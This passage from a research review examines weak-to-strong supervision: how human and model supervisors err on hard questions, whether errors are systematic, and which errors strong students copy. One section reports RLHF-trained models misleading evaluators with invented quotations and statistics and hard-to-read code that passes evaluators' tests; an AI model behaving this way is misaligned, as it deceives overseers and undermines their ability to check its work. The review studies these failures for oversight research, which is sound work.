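Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments in which people with little relevant knowledge worked with a model that was usually right. In the first, 192 people recruited through the website Prolific each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. The researchers had tested GPT-3.5 on every question beforehand and chose each person's four so that it had answered exactly three correctly.

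Alone, people were right on 55% of the questions, slightly better than guessing. After talking to the model, they were right on 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always giving the model's original answer. Half of them had read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. That half scored 73% and the other half 69%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

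People did much worse on the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. Each participant had one such question, and only 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. This error rate of 62.5% is higher than the 50% expected from guessing, so something was leading people towards the wrong answer. The overall accuracy implies that they were wrong on only about 18% of the other questions.

Part of that pull may have existed before the conversation, if the questions that misled GPT-3.5 also misled people. The 192 answers also cover only 48 different questions, so a few very misleading ones could have a large effect. But the model clearly had some influence, because after the conversation the odds people gave its original answer had risen by a factor of about 4.5 when that answer was right and had more than doubled even when it was wrong. People could therefore partly tell good answers from bad ones, but on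 average a wrong answer still persuaded them.

Participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies in only 40 of the 72 successes. Catching contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong. In another 20 successes, GPT-3.5 switched to arguing for the correct answer during the conversation. The other 12 involved slips, prior knowledge, outside help or no useful information. Reading arguments for both options helped with the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

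Their second experiment gave people better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 two-option questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In fact, 75% were correct. Half the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

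The list did not help participants, who were right on 73% of the questions with it and 74% without it. Research tended to make participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. The explanation for a wrong answer often contains many true statements, and participants may have trusted the conclusion more each time they confirmed one. The effect also appeared among the 39 people who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

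A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were right on 73% of the questions, about the same as the people who had seen the answers, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points against 4 among people who saw GPT-4's answers without the list. If people made independent mistakes on 26% of 48 equally hard questions, their scores would typically have a standard deviation of about 6 points. The narrower spread among those who saw the answers suggests that they were wrong on largely the same questions, as they would be if most of them kept GPT-4's answer.

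The group had only ten people, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign them to it at random. Still, the comparison suggests that replacing people's own mistakes with the model's can leave the error rate almost unchanged while making the mistakes much easier to predict.

Neither experiment varied difficulty within a task. All the questions were hard for the participants, and the four subjects did not form a scale from easy to hard. Recchia and colleagues call for tests of how well people supervise models as problems become harder.

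### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

The models in those experiments had not been trained specifically to convince their evaluators on these tasks. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when training rewards answers that people are likely to approve. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of this kind, a second model usually learns to predict people's judgments, and the main model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

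One task again used QuALITY, now with two options per question. A 7-billion-parameter model chose an option and argued for it, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They could write test cases and run the program. For each task, the evaluators judged the model's answers to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them.

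The researchers tried two rewards for QuALITY, one that imitated earlier evaluators' judgments of similar arguments and one based on people's general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
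|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models had barely become more accurate.

The last column is the best evidence on persuasion, because Wen and colleagues calculated it only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The questions, the time limit and the pool of evaluators stayed the same, so a change in difficulty can't explain the increase. On QuALITY, the evaluators went from slightly better than guessing at spotting wrong answers to clearly worse. With two options, an error rate of 65% or 70% means that most people gave the wrong answer that the model had argued for. On programming, the error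 rate stayed just below half.

Less effort doesn't explain the increase either. Readers used the full three minutes with both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

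Errors in the trained models' answers were harder to spot for identifiable reasons. On QuALITY, the original model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented quotations and statistics more convincing. On programming problems, the trained model's code was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on tests, and incorrect programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote. A student model could learn features like these, because they depend on the answer it is judging and not on one evaluator's bad luck.

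Wen and colleagues compared two tasks, each with one time limit and one level of skill, and did not sort the questions by difficulty. Their results show that persuasion can raise the error rate even when difficulty stays the same. Persuasion probably works better on harder questions, where people are less able to check an argument, but the experiment did not test this.

### Experiments that sort questions by difficulty

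Some recent work varies difficulty within one task, usually to check a dataset's difficulty labels. *PARSE* (2026), a benchmark of questions in Persian, labels each question as easy, medium or hard. Three people answered 270 of the questions without knowing these labels. For every type of question, they did best on the easy ones and worst on the hard ones.

*KNIGHT* (2026) describes a system that writes multiple-choice questions from a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. A question's difficulty level depends on how deep in the network its facts lie. Thirty people answered 40 questions each, and their error rate rose from Level 1 to Level 3. A language model's uncertainty on the same questions also rose, and more steeply.

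Neither result is circular, because the difficulty labels existed before anyone answered. Both are more direct evidence that people err more often on harder questions than any comparison between MMLU and QuALITY. But three annotators are too few to establish the shape of the curve relating error rate to difficulty, though they are enough to confirm the order of the difficulty levels, and the participants in *KNIGHT* were experts rather than typical weak supervisors. Chess ratings would give a much more detailed curve, but they are based on players' failures, so they can't independently confirm that people fail more on harder puzzles.

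Making a question harder can also affect which wrong answer people choose. *Difficulty-Controllable Cloze Question Distractor Generation* (2025) reports a test in which ten proficient English speakers answered 50 fill-in-the-blank questions. Each question had the correct answer, a wrong option from the original dataset, and two wrong options written by a model, one meant to be easy to reject and the other hard.

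| Option | How often people chose it |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 83.2% |
| Wrong option written to be hard to reject | 9.4% |
| Wrong option from the original dataset | 7.0% |
| Wrong option written to be easy to reject | 0.4% |

People almost never chose the wrong option that was easy to rule out, so their errors were partly predictable from the options alone. If they had guessed blindly whenever they did not know the answer, each wrong option would have received about 5.6% of the choices. This pattern could arise without a shared misconception, because people who ruled out the easy option and guessed among the other three would choose the two remaining wrong options about equally often. Those two options received 9.4% and 7.0% of the choices, a gap small enough to be chance.

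A student that learns the most common label is wrong only on questions where supervisors choose one wrong option more often than the correct one. Averages over 50 questions can hide a few such questions, and finding them requires comparing different people's answers to the same question.

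## Whether errors on hard questions are more systematic

Supervisors who answer hard questions wrong may be guessing, or they may hold misconceptions. If they are guessing, their wrong answers should spread evenly over the wrong options, whereas misconceptions should make them concentrate on particular options.

Random and systematic errors can occur at the same rate, but a student trained on the labels can learn different things from them. If a weak supervisor mislabels 60% of a group of similar four-option questions, the correct option gets 40% of the labels. If the wrong answers are spread evenly, each wrong option gets 20%, so a student that learns the most common label learns the right answer. If three quarters of the wrong answers go to one recognisable kind of option, that option gets 45% of the labels, and the student learns to choose it instead.

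The same concentration does no harm on easy questions, where a 20% error rate would give the favoured wrong option 15% of the labels and the correct one 80%. The wrong option overtakes the correct one only when the error rate passes about 57%. Errors on hard questions can therefore mislead a student more even if they are no more systematic than errors on easy ones.

Studies of language models have found many repeated and shared errors on hard questions. There is much less evidence that these errors make up a larger share of mistakes on hard questions than on easy ones, mainly because few studies compare the two.

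### Four tests for systematic errors

| Test | If the supervisor guesses | If it holds a misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question again | The wrong answer changes | The same wrong answer recurs |
| Compare two supervisors that are both wrong, with four options | They match a third of the time | They match more often, if they share the misconception |
| Compare accuracy with guessing | Accuracy is at or above chance | Accuracy can fall below chance |
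| Predict errors from the question | Only the difficulty bin helps | Other features of the question help too |

Asking the same question again is informative only if the model answers with some randomness. A recurring error may also be so specific to one question that a student could memorise it but never apply it to new questions.

Wrong answers can only be usefully compared on questions with at least three options. On a yes/no question there is only one wrong answer, so two supervisors that are both wrong always match. Most weak-to-strong experiments, including those of Burns and colleagues, therefore can't be used for this comparison unless researchers go back to the original multiple-choice questions. Even with four options, a match rate slightly above a third, the rate expected from random guessing, may reflect partial knowledge. If both supervisors can rule out the same wrong option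 and guess among the rest, they will match on half of the questions they both get wrong.

Accuracy below chance is strong evidence that something is drawing the supervisor toward wrong answers, but many systematic errors don't lower accuracy that far. As with difficulty bins, researchers have to choose the questions without looking at the answers of the supervisor they are testing.

Predicting a supervisor's errors from the question is closest to what a student model does. Researchers can look for features that wrong answers share, or change one feature and see whether the errors change too.

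### Error consistency and CAPA

Two accurate supervisors agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Error consistency, a measure first used to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The observed agreement is the share of questions that both supervisors get right or both get wrong. The expected agreement is the share that two unrelated supervisors with the same accuracies would reach. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, it equals a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). For two supervisors that are each 90% accurate, it is 82%. A k of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and a k of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same questions.

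This measure ignores which wrong answer each supervisor gives. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) proposed an alternative, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), partly to explain why strong students gain more from some supervisors than from others. For each question, CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer option and adds up the products. The result is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement.

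For questions with m options, the expected agreement is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The division by m − 1 assumes that unrelated models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. CAPA then uses the same formula as k.

Suppose two models always answer with full confidence, and each gets 40% of a set of four-option questions right. If their successes are independent, both are right on 16% of the questions and both are wrong on 36%, so error consistency is 0. If they choose the same wrong option whenever both are wrong, they give the same answer on 52% of the questions, compared with the 28% expected by chance, and CAPA is 0.33. On yes/no questions answered with full confidence, the two measures are identical.

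### How difficulty alone produces agreement

Both measures calculate expected agreement from averages over all questions, as if every question were equally hard. When difficulty varies, two supervisors fail together on the hard questions even if neither influences the other and they share no misconception.

The pool of 1,000 yes/no questions shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two supervisors have the same error rates in each bin, and their errors are independent within each bin:

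| Difficulty bin | Questions | Error rate of each supervisor | Questions both get wrong, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 5% | 1.5 |
| Medium | 300 | 20% | 12 |
| Hard | 100 | 45% | 20.25 |
| All | 1,000 | 13.5% | 33.75 |

Both supervisors are wrong on 3.4% of the questions. With an overall error rate of 13.5%, we would expect only 1.8% if their errors were independent. Observed agreement is 79.8% and expected agreement is 76.6%, so k is about 0.13 overall, but it is 0 within each bin.

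For comparison, Goel and colleagues measured a CAPA of 0.17 between two instruction-tuned models, Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.04 between their base versions. CAPA and k are different measures, and this pool's mix of questions differs from that of real benchmarks, but an artefact of 0.13 is too large to ignore.

The remedy is to calculate agreement separately for each difficulty bin, and the bins have to be narrow. Suppose half of the four-option questions in a bin have an error rate of 25% and the other half have a rate of 65%. Two supervisors that make independent errors on each question would still have a k of about 0.16 within this bin.

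The same problem affects simpler comparisons. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compares models' answers to the same question in English and in another language. The two answers matched in 11,401 cases, and in 225 of those both were wrong. These shared errors were concentrated on hard questions, but errors of every kind are more common there. To show that errors are more systematic on hard questions, one would have to find that when both answers are wrong, they match more often on hard questions than on easy ones.

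### Whether the same error recurs

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports a version of the resampling test on hard tasks. Four models each attempted 200 tasks several times, choosing a series of actions in each run. A task counted as hard if the models got it right in fewer than 40% of all runs, which gave 36 hard tasks, or 144 combinations of task and model.

In 36% of these combinations, the model used at most two different sequences of actions and was wrong in most runs. In 29%, it used at least four sequences and was never right. Stable and unstable failures were both common, so neither fixed misconceptions nor guessing alone can describe the errors on hard tasks.

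The study measured whether the actions recurred, so it is less informative about the wrong answers. A model can reach the same wrong answer by different steps, or repeat its steps and give a different answer. The two percentages also cover only hard tasks, so they don't show whether stable failures make up a larger share of failures on hard tasks than on easy ones.

Under strict scoring, models that acted consistently on hard tasks were right less often than models that did not. Under looser scoring, which accepted answers that partly overlapped with the correct one, they were right 9 to 16 percentage points more often. Some of the wrong answers that models seemed to commit to were therefore probably nearly correct.

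### Whether two supervisors choose the same wrong answer

The largest study of matching wrong answers is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used existing results from two public leaderboards and looked only at questions that both models in a pair had got wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average match rate | Match rate expected from guessing |
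|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than guessing would predict. Looking only at joint errors also avoids the problem in the 1,000-question pool, because failing together more often does not in itself raise the match rate.

A match rate of 60% is about what we would see if, on every question, three quarters of the wrong answers were the same option and the models otherwise chose independently. The example at the start of the section has the same concentration, so if it were typical of hard questions, a student could learn many wrong answers from them. However, 60% is an average, and match rates vary a lot. Some pairs may also be nearly the same model under two names. One pair on Helm, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong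 answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

They did not sort the questions by difficulty, but they found that more accurate models more often chose the same wrong answer when both erred. In their statistical model of the Helm results, two models from different companies choose the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both miss if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and on 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. An accurate model gets most easy questions right, so its errors fall on harder ones. We would expect this trend if harder questions had more attractive wrong options.

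Other explanations fit this pattern equally well. More accurate models may have learned from more similar data. Some gold labels may also be wrong. If two capable models give the correct answer to a mislabelled question, both are marked wrong and their answers match, just as they would if the models shared a misconception. As a model makes fewer real errors, mislabelled questions make up a larger share of its recorded errors.

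*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher rate of agreement on wrong answers. It tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure could be the match rate between pairs of models, for which guessing would give 33%. It could also be the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, for which guessing would give 67% on questions that exactly two models missed. The result is well above chance on either reading, but how far above depends on which is right.

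Manrique and colleagues also combined the 15 models' answers by majority vote. The vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, and they conclude that voting does not help. But the models' average accuracy was about 75%, so the vote made nearly two fifths fewer errors than a typical model. It still failed on about 48 questions. On all but five of these, at least one model gave the right answer, but too few did for it to win the vote.

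Two models can give the same wrong answer because of something they share, or because that answer looks convincing to almost any reader, in which case even unrelated models will often choose it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to correct for the effect of such convincing wrong answers. They collected five answers to each question from each of 38 models on ten benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond. For each pair of models, they compared every answer from one with every answer from the other. They calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the comparisons in which at least one was wrong.

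They estimated how often this would happen by chance from the two models' error rates and how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the corrected score averaged about 0.14, both for the pairs whose ordinary writing was most similar in meaning and for the pairs whose writing was least similar. Models therefore seem to share some errors beyond those caused by wrong options that attract models in general.

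Part of this excess may still come from difficulty. The correction allows for attractive options, but it uses each model's overall error rate to estimate how often both will be wrong. The same formula gives a score of about 0.08 for the two independent supervisors in the 1,000-question pool. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their score combines how often models fail on the same question and how often they then choose the same answer.

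Tieman and Markou's main result is that pairs of models that wrote less alike shared fewer wrong answers, even when the models were similarly accurate and their replies were similar in meaning. They measured how alike two models wrote by compressing their replies to open-ended prompts and checking how much one reply helped to compress the other, after allowing for how often each character appeared. The correlation between difference in writing and shared errors averaged −0.22 across benchmarks. It was strongest on Humanity's Last Exam (−0.45), a set of expert-level questions, and on GPQA-Diamond (−0.34). Both benchmarks are very hard, so models' shared habits might matter more when they don't know the answer. But benchmarks differ in many other ways, and the study did not compare easy and hard questions within one benchmark.

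### The comparison between easy and hard questions

Goel and colleagues made this comparison to test whether question difficulty could explain their finding that more capable models had higher CAPA scores with each other. They used the results of 130 models on MMLU-Pro and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They sorted the questions by the share of models that answered correctly, then calculated the average CAPA at each level of difficulty.

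CAPA was about the same at every difficulty level, with only a slight rise on the hardest questions. Goel and colleagues concluded that difficulty was not a significant cause of the trend they had found. Their result is also evidence against the idea that errors become much more alike as questions get harder.

Even the slight rise may come partly from the definition of difficulty. Models that guess on a ten-option question are right 10% of the time. If only 3% of 130 models answer such a question correctly, something in the question is probably misleading them. Sorting questions by the share of models that answer correctly therefore puts the most misleading ones in the hardest group.

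CAPA could also miss a real increase, because it depends on how confident the models are. Suppose two models each give a probability of 40% to the same wrong option on every four-option question, and 20% to each of the other three options. They would always choose the same wrong answer, but their CAPA would be only about 0.04. If they gave the same wrong answers with full confidence, it would be 1. Models tend to be less confident on hard questions, so CAPA could stay flat even if the share of matching wrong answers grew. A better test would be to calculate Kim and colleagues' match rate separately for each difficulty bin, and the leaderboards they used already contain the necessary answers.

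### Whether the question predicts the error

Even when two models share an error, a student can carry it over to new questions only if several answers are wrong for the same reason. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested 24 models on 500 MMLU questions and looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. He used a statistical model to remove the effects of each model's overall skill and each question's difficulty.

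The largest remaining pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, not from the subject of the questions. This preference was mostly in one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. Ali confirmed this by moving the options to different letters and asking again. The pattern followed the letter of the correct answer, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.64, and hardly followed the question.

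Guesses can be systematic. Ali estimates that Llama-3.2-1B chose "A" for 90% of its guesses. Suppose a supervisor with this habit knows 80% of the answers to easy questions and 20% of the answers to hard ones. When the correct answer is not "A", it will still answer about 81% of easy questions correctly. It will answer only 23% of hard ones correctly and choose "A" on 72% of them. A student would learn to answer "A" only from the labels on the hard questions, even though the supervisor's guessing habit is the same in both bins. Errors can therefore come from biased guessing as well as from evenly spread guesses or misconceptions, and the bias matters more as questions get harder. Researchers can detect and largely cancel this bias by rotating the answer options.

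Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right with the options in all four positions. Little structure remained, and the result was just statistically significant (p-values of 0.026 and 0.041). It was no longer significant when he kept only one model from each group of near-duplicates. This is evidence against strong misconceptions that run through many questions, but the test could miss weaker ones. In simulations, Ali added a second skill that affected 125 science and maths questions. The test nearly always detected this skill when it was as strong as overall skill, but only about a fifth of the time when it was half as strong.

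These results don't conflict with Kim and colleagues' high match rates, because Ali recorded only whether each answer was right. If each question had a tempting wrong option unrelated to those of other questions, two models that were both wrong would often choose the same answer, but there would be no groups of questions that models tended to get wrong together. A student could memorise such errors from its training questions without learning a misconception it could apply to new ones. Ali did not divide the questions by difficulty, so the hardest questions may still share misconceptions more than the rest do.

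Some errors recur in a recognisable form. *MSQA* (2026) tests factual knowledge of different cultures in several languages. The most common error was misidentifying a cultural symbol, often by choosing one that is better known worldwide when the model could identify only the general region or topic. Across eight models, the average score was 54.7 on easy and medium questions and 38.9 on hard ones, which concern less visible local knowledge. Models may choose familiar answers more often when the right one is obscure, but the breakdown of errors combines all difficulty levels, so it can't confirm this.

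Errors on the hardest questions in the Colombian-law benchmark can have mixed causes. All 15 models missed the same five of the 305 questions. If the models had guessed at random, they would all have missed a given question only 1.3% of the time, so most of these five probably contained something misleading. Manrique and colleagues attribute the errors on two of them to the correct answer being of the type "both" or "none of the above". Models tended to pass over such answers for a more concrete option, a habit that a student could easily learn.

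Other questions among the ten hardest were difficult for reasons that had little to do with misconceptions. Two depended on a government resolution that the models had not received. One concerned a court ruling that was probably too recent for their training data, and another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Sorting questions by how many models fail them puts all these kinds of difficulty in the same bin, and a high match rate there would not show which kind caused the supervisor's errors.

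Predictable errors also occur on easy questions. In Akimitsu's experiment, the irrelevant passages harmed performance most on the problems that the models had rated easiest.

### Human judgement on hard tasks

Recchia and colleagues' human participants also did worse than chance on the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, so their errors on these hard questions were partly systematic. The experiment can't show whether people's errors become more systematic as difficulty rises.

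Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that people make systematic errors on an important class of tasks, which they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". They define these as tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An example is judging whether a set of test results shows that a model is safe. They think many such tasks arise in AI safety research, which there are plans to hand over to AI systems.

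Systematic error is therefore part of the definition, and the open question is how many tasks fit it. Bowkis and colleagues rely mainly on examples from the history of science. For instance, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had little evidence for it. This shows that experts can share a mistake for decades, but famous mistakes alone aren't enough to calculate an error rate.

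They also describe how errors could become more systematic even if people's judgement stayed the same. Training an AI system on human approval discourages the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Suppose a system makes two kinds of mistake equally often, and reviewers catch 90% of the first kind and 20% of the second. If training removed every mistake they caught, 89% of the remaining mistakes would be of the second kind. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training for approval made wrong answers more convincing, which supports this part of the argument.

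Fuzziness and difficulty are different properties of a task. Bowkis and colleagues point out that recognising a bus in a photograph is a fuzzy task, because it is difficult to write down exact criteria for it, but people do it easily. A competition maths problem can be very hard and still have an answer that anyone can check. The multiple-choice results above therefore neither confirm nor refute their argument. Testing it directly would be difficult, because all four tests require someone to know which answers are wrong.

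## Which kinds of error a strong student copies

Natural labels on hard questions contain random and systematic errors in unknown proportions, so it is difficult to tell which kind a student copies. Researchers can avoid this problem by introducing errors deliberately. They keep the error rate fixed, change only the pattern of the errors, and see what the student learns.

### The same error rate with different errors

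Burns and colleagues did this with SciQ, a set of science questions. They ran each question through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded the model's internal representation of it as a list of numbers, called features. They then trained linear probes on these features. Linear probes are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the features and leave the model unchanged. Each weak supervisor could use only the first part of the list, while the student could use all of it, so the student could imitate the supervisor perfectly by ignoring the extra features. The supervisors learned from 10,000 questions with gold labels and then labelled another 13,000 for the student.

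For comparison, the researchers produced labels with the same error rate by flipping gold labels at random. They also made a mixture by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor with 300 features.

| Errors in the weak labels | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Errors of a supervisor that the student can imitate | Little better than the supervisor's |
| Random flips, same error rate | Much higher than the labels' |
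| Both | Close to the supervisor's before the random flips |

The mixture is the most informative case, because natural labels probably contain both kinds of error. The student recovered most of the accuracy lost to the random flips but did not become much more accurate than the supervisor was without them. Even in the first case, the student did not imitate the supervisor perfectly, which Burns and colleagues attribute to limited data and light regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting its training labels too closely.

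In a second experiment they fine-tuned whole models on several datasets. They started from gold labels and flipped as many as the weak model got wrong, choosing which ones to flip in five ways:

- at random
- the longest questions
- the shortest questions
- the questions on which the strong ceiling was least confident
- the questions on which it was most confidently correct.

The students' accuracy and how it changed during training both varied greatly with the type of label error. Students trained on randomly flipped labels often kept improving throughout. When the longest questions had the wrong labels, students learned the errors very quickly, because length is easy to detect. Students trained on a real weak model's labels often improved at first and then began to learn that model's errors.

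Flipping the labels on the least confident questions comes closest to imitating a supervisor that fails on hard ones. But it makes all of those labels wrong, whereas a supervisor that guessed on yes/no questions would get about half right. The flipped labels therefore resemble those of a supervisor with firm misconceptions about everything hard, and such a supervisor is probably rare.

Burns and colleagues chose these error patterns themselves. Experiments with artificial errors show how a student responds to a particular kind of error, but they can't show that weak supervisors naturally make that kind of error on hard questions.

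### The weak label in the prompt, and the confidence loss

Burns and colleagues also tested an extreme case. They added the weak supervisor's verdict on the answer, "correct" or "incorrect", to every prompt and asked for the student's own verdict. The student could match its training labels just by repeating the supervisor's verdict. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, so the students were almost exactly as accurate as their supervisors.

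Under these conditions, the student can predict any error, even a random one, because it can read the error in the prompt. A dataset that records who labelled each question, or how long they took, could make some errors easier to copy in the same way.

The researchers repeated the test with their best method for language tasks, an auxiliary confidence loss. A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. Ordinary training uses cross-entropy (CE), which grows as the student's probabilities move away from the weak label. The confidence loss adds a second term, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answer:

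loss = (1 − α) · CE(student, weak label) + α · CE(student, student's own rounded answer)

This amounts to training the student on a blend of the two:

target = (1 − α) · weak label + α · student's own rounded answer

The weight α starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The method converts the student's answers to "yes" or "no" using a threshold, which it adjusts so that half of each batch falls on each side. This works because the two answers are equally common in the data, and it would need changing for other tasks.

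Suppose the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9, which rounds to 1. At the start of training the target is 0.3, so the loss pulls the student towards "no". Once α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, and the student can keep its answer.

Once α passes 0.5, the student's own answer determines which side of 0.5 the target falls on, whatever the weak label is. For the largest students, this happens about 13% of the way through training. Their answers can still change after that, because training on one question affects their answers to others, but the answers they give at that stage matter a great deal.

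With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR across the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, probably because it favors the student's predictions over the supervisor's labels, and a small student's predictions are less likely to be correct. It also doesn't protect against confident student errors that don't come from the supervisor.

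Putting the weak label in the prompt cut the average PGR under the confidence loss from about 0.8 to 0.046. Results varied between tasks, and the student still gained something in several of them. The average was probably low because students learned to repeat the weak label while α was still low. Their own answers were then already copies, and the second term made them more confident in those copies.

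### Why the student learns the majority label

With enough yes/no labels, a student learns the most common label in each group of questions that it can tell apart from the others. Let w be a group's share of all questions and e the share of its labels that are wrong. The supervisor's error rate is the sum of w × e over all groups. The student's error rate is the sum of w over the groups where e is above one half, because it gets every question in those groups wrong and makes no errors in the others.

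If 45 of 100 hard questions have wrong labels and the errors are random, the student corrects them all. Suppose instead that the questions belong to two groups of 50, with error rates of 5% and 85%:

| Group | Questions | Wrong labels, on average | Student's errors if it can tell the groups apart | Student's errors if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 42.5 | 50 | 0 |
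| Both | 100 | 45 | 50 | 0 |

A student that can tell the groups apart gets half the questions wrong, more than its supervisor does. It corrects the 2.5 errors in group A, but in group B it also gets wrong the 7.5 questions that the supervisor got right. If the strong ceiling is 100%, its PGR is (50 − 55) / (100 − 55), or about −0.11. A less perceptive student, which sees only one mixed group, gets everything right. A more able student can therefore do worse if its ability helps it recognise where the supervisor goes wrong.

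Besides plenty of labels, the calculation depends on several assumptions, none of which real training satisfies perfectly. The student's only training objective must be to match the labels. Either all the questions in a group have the same correct answer, or the student can work out the correct answers and learn whether the labels agree with them. Within a group, nothing else about a question can help predict an error. The test questions must also come from the same mix of groups as the training questions.

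Limited data does more harm when errors are random and common. Suppose that a student simply follows the majority of the labels it happens to receive. The table shows how often wrong labels would outnumber correct ones:

| Labels in the group | Expected error rate of 45% | Expected error rate of 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 37% | 99.7% |
| 101 | 16% | Almost 100% |
| 1,001 | Under 0.1% | Almost 100% |

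A student can learn a supervisor's strong misconception from a dozen examples, but it needs hundreds to average out random errors that affect 45% of the labels. Hard questions are often scarce, so a student could copy the supervisor's misconceptions about them long before it had enough labels to average out the random errors.

Regularisation discourages fine distinctions, so it may lead the student to treat the two groups as one. This helps only when most labels in the merged group are correct, as in the example above. If group A had 30 questions and group B had 70, 61% of all the labels would be wrong, and a student that merged the groups would get all 100 questions wrong, rather than the 70 it would get wrong by keeping them separate.

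Prior knowledge should also help, because a pretrained student may be able to produce the right answers before it is trained on any weak labels. Bayesian reasoning, which weighs each possible explanation by how well it predicted the data, gives an idea of how long this protection lasts. Suppose a student starts with all the right answers and two possible explanations for the labels: they are the truth with 45% random errors, or they come from a supervisor with the error rates of groups A and B. The student initially treats the first explanation as a million times more likely. If the second is true, about 37 labels are enough, on average, to make the two equally likely. With a milder pattern, in which the groups have error rates of 35% and 55%, it takes about 680.

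Treating each label as weaker evidence only delays imitation. If each label counted for a tenth as much, the student would need about 370 labels instead of 37. Preventing imitation altogether would require limiting the combined weight of all the labels, however many there are.

Fine-tuning a neural network is not Bayesian reasoning, so these numbers are only illustrative. The main uncertainty is whether the second explanation is available to the student. A large model may never have learned anything that helps it predict a particular small model's mistakes, which would make them hard to copy. Burns and colleagues expect future models to know human behaviour very well. If so, a student may predict its human supervisors' mistakes much more easily than today's students predict those of small models.

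### Correction through neighbouring examples

The majority argument takes the groups as given. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) derive a related result from the similarity between examples. In their analysis, a student can correct its supervisor's errors if mislabelled examples have correctly labelled neighbours and the student tends to give neighbours the same answer. Copying a wrong label would then mean getting some of the neighbours wrong too, so the student would fit the training labels less well.

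They express this as an upper limit on the student's error rate within a class, such as all positive film reviews. In the simplest version, the student's error rate is at most

2α / (1 − 2α) · r + d + α(1 − 1.5c)

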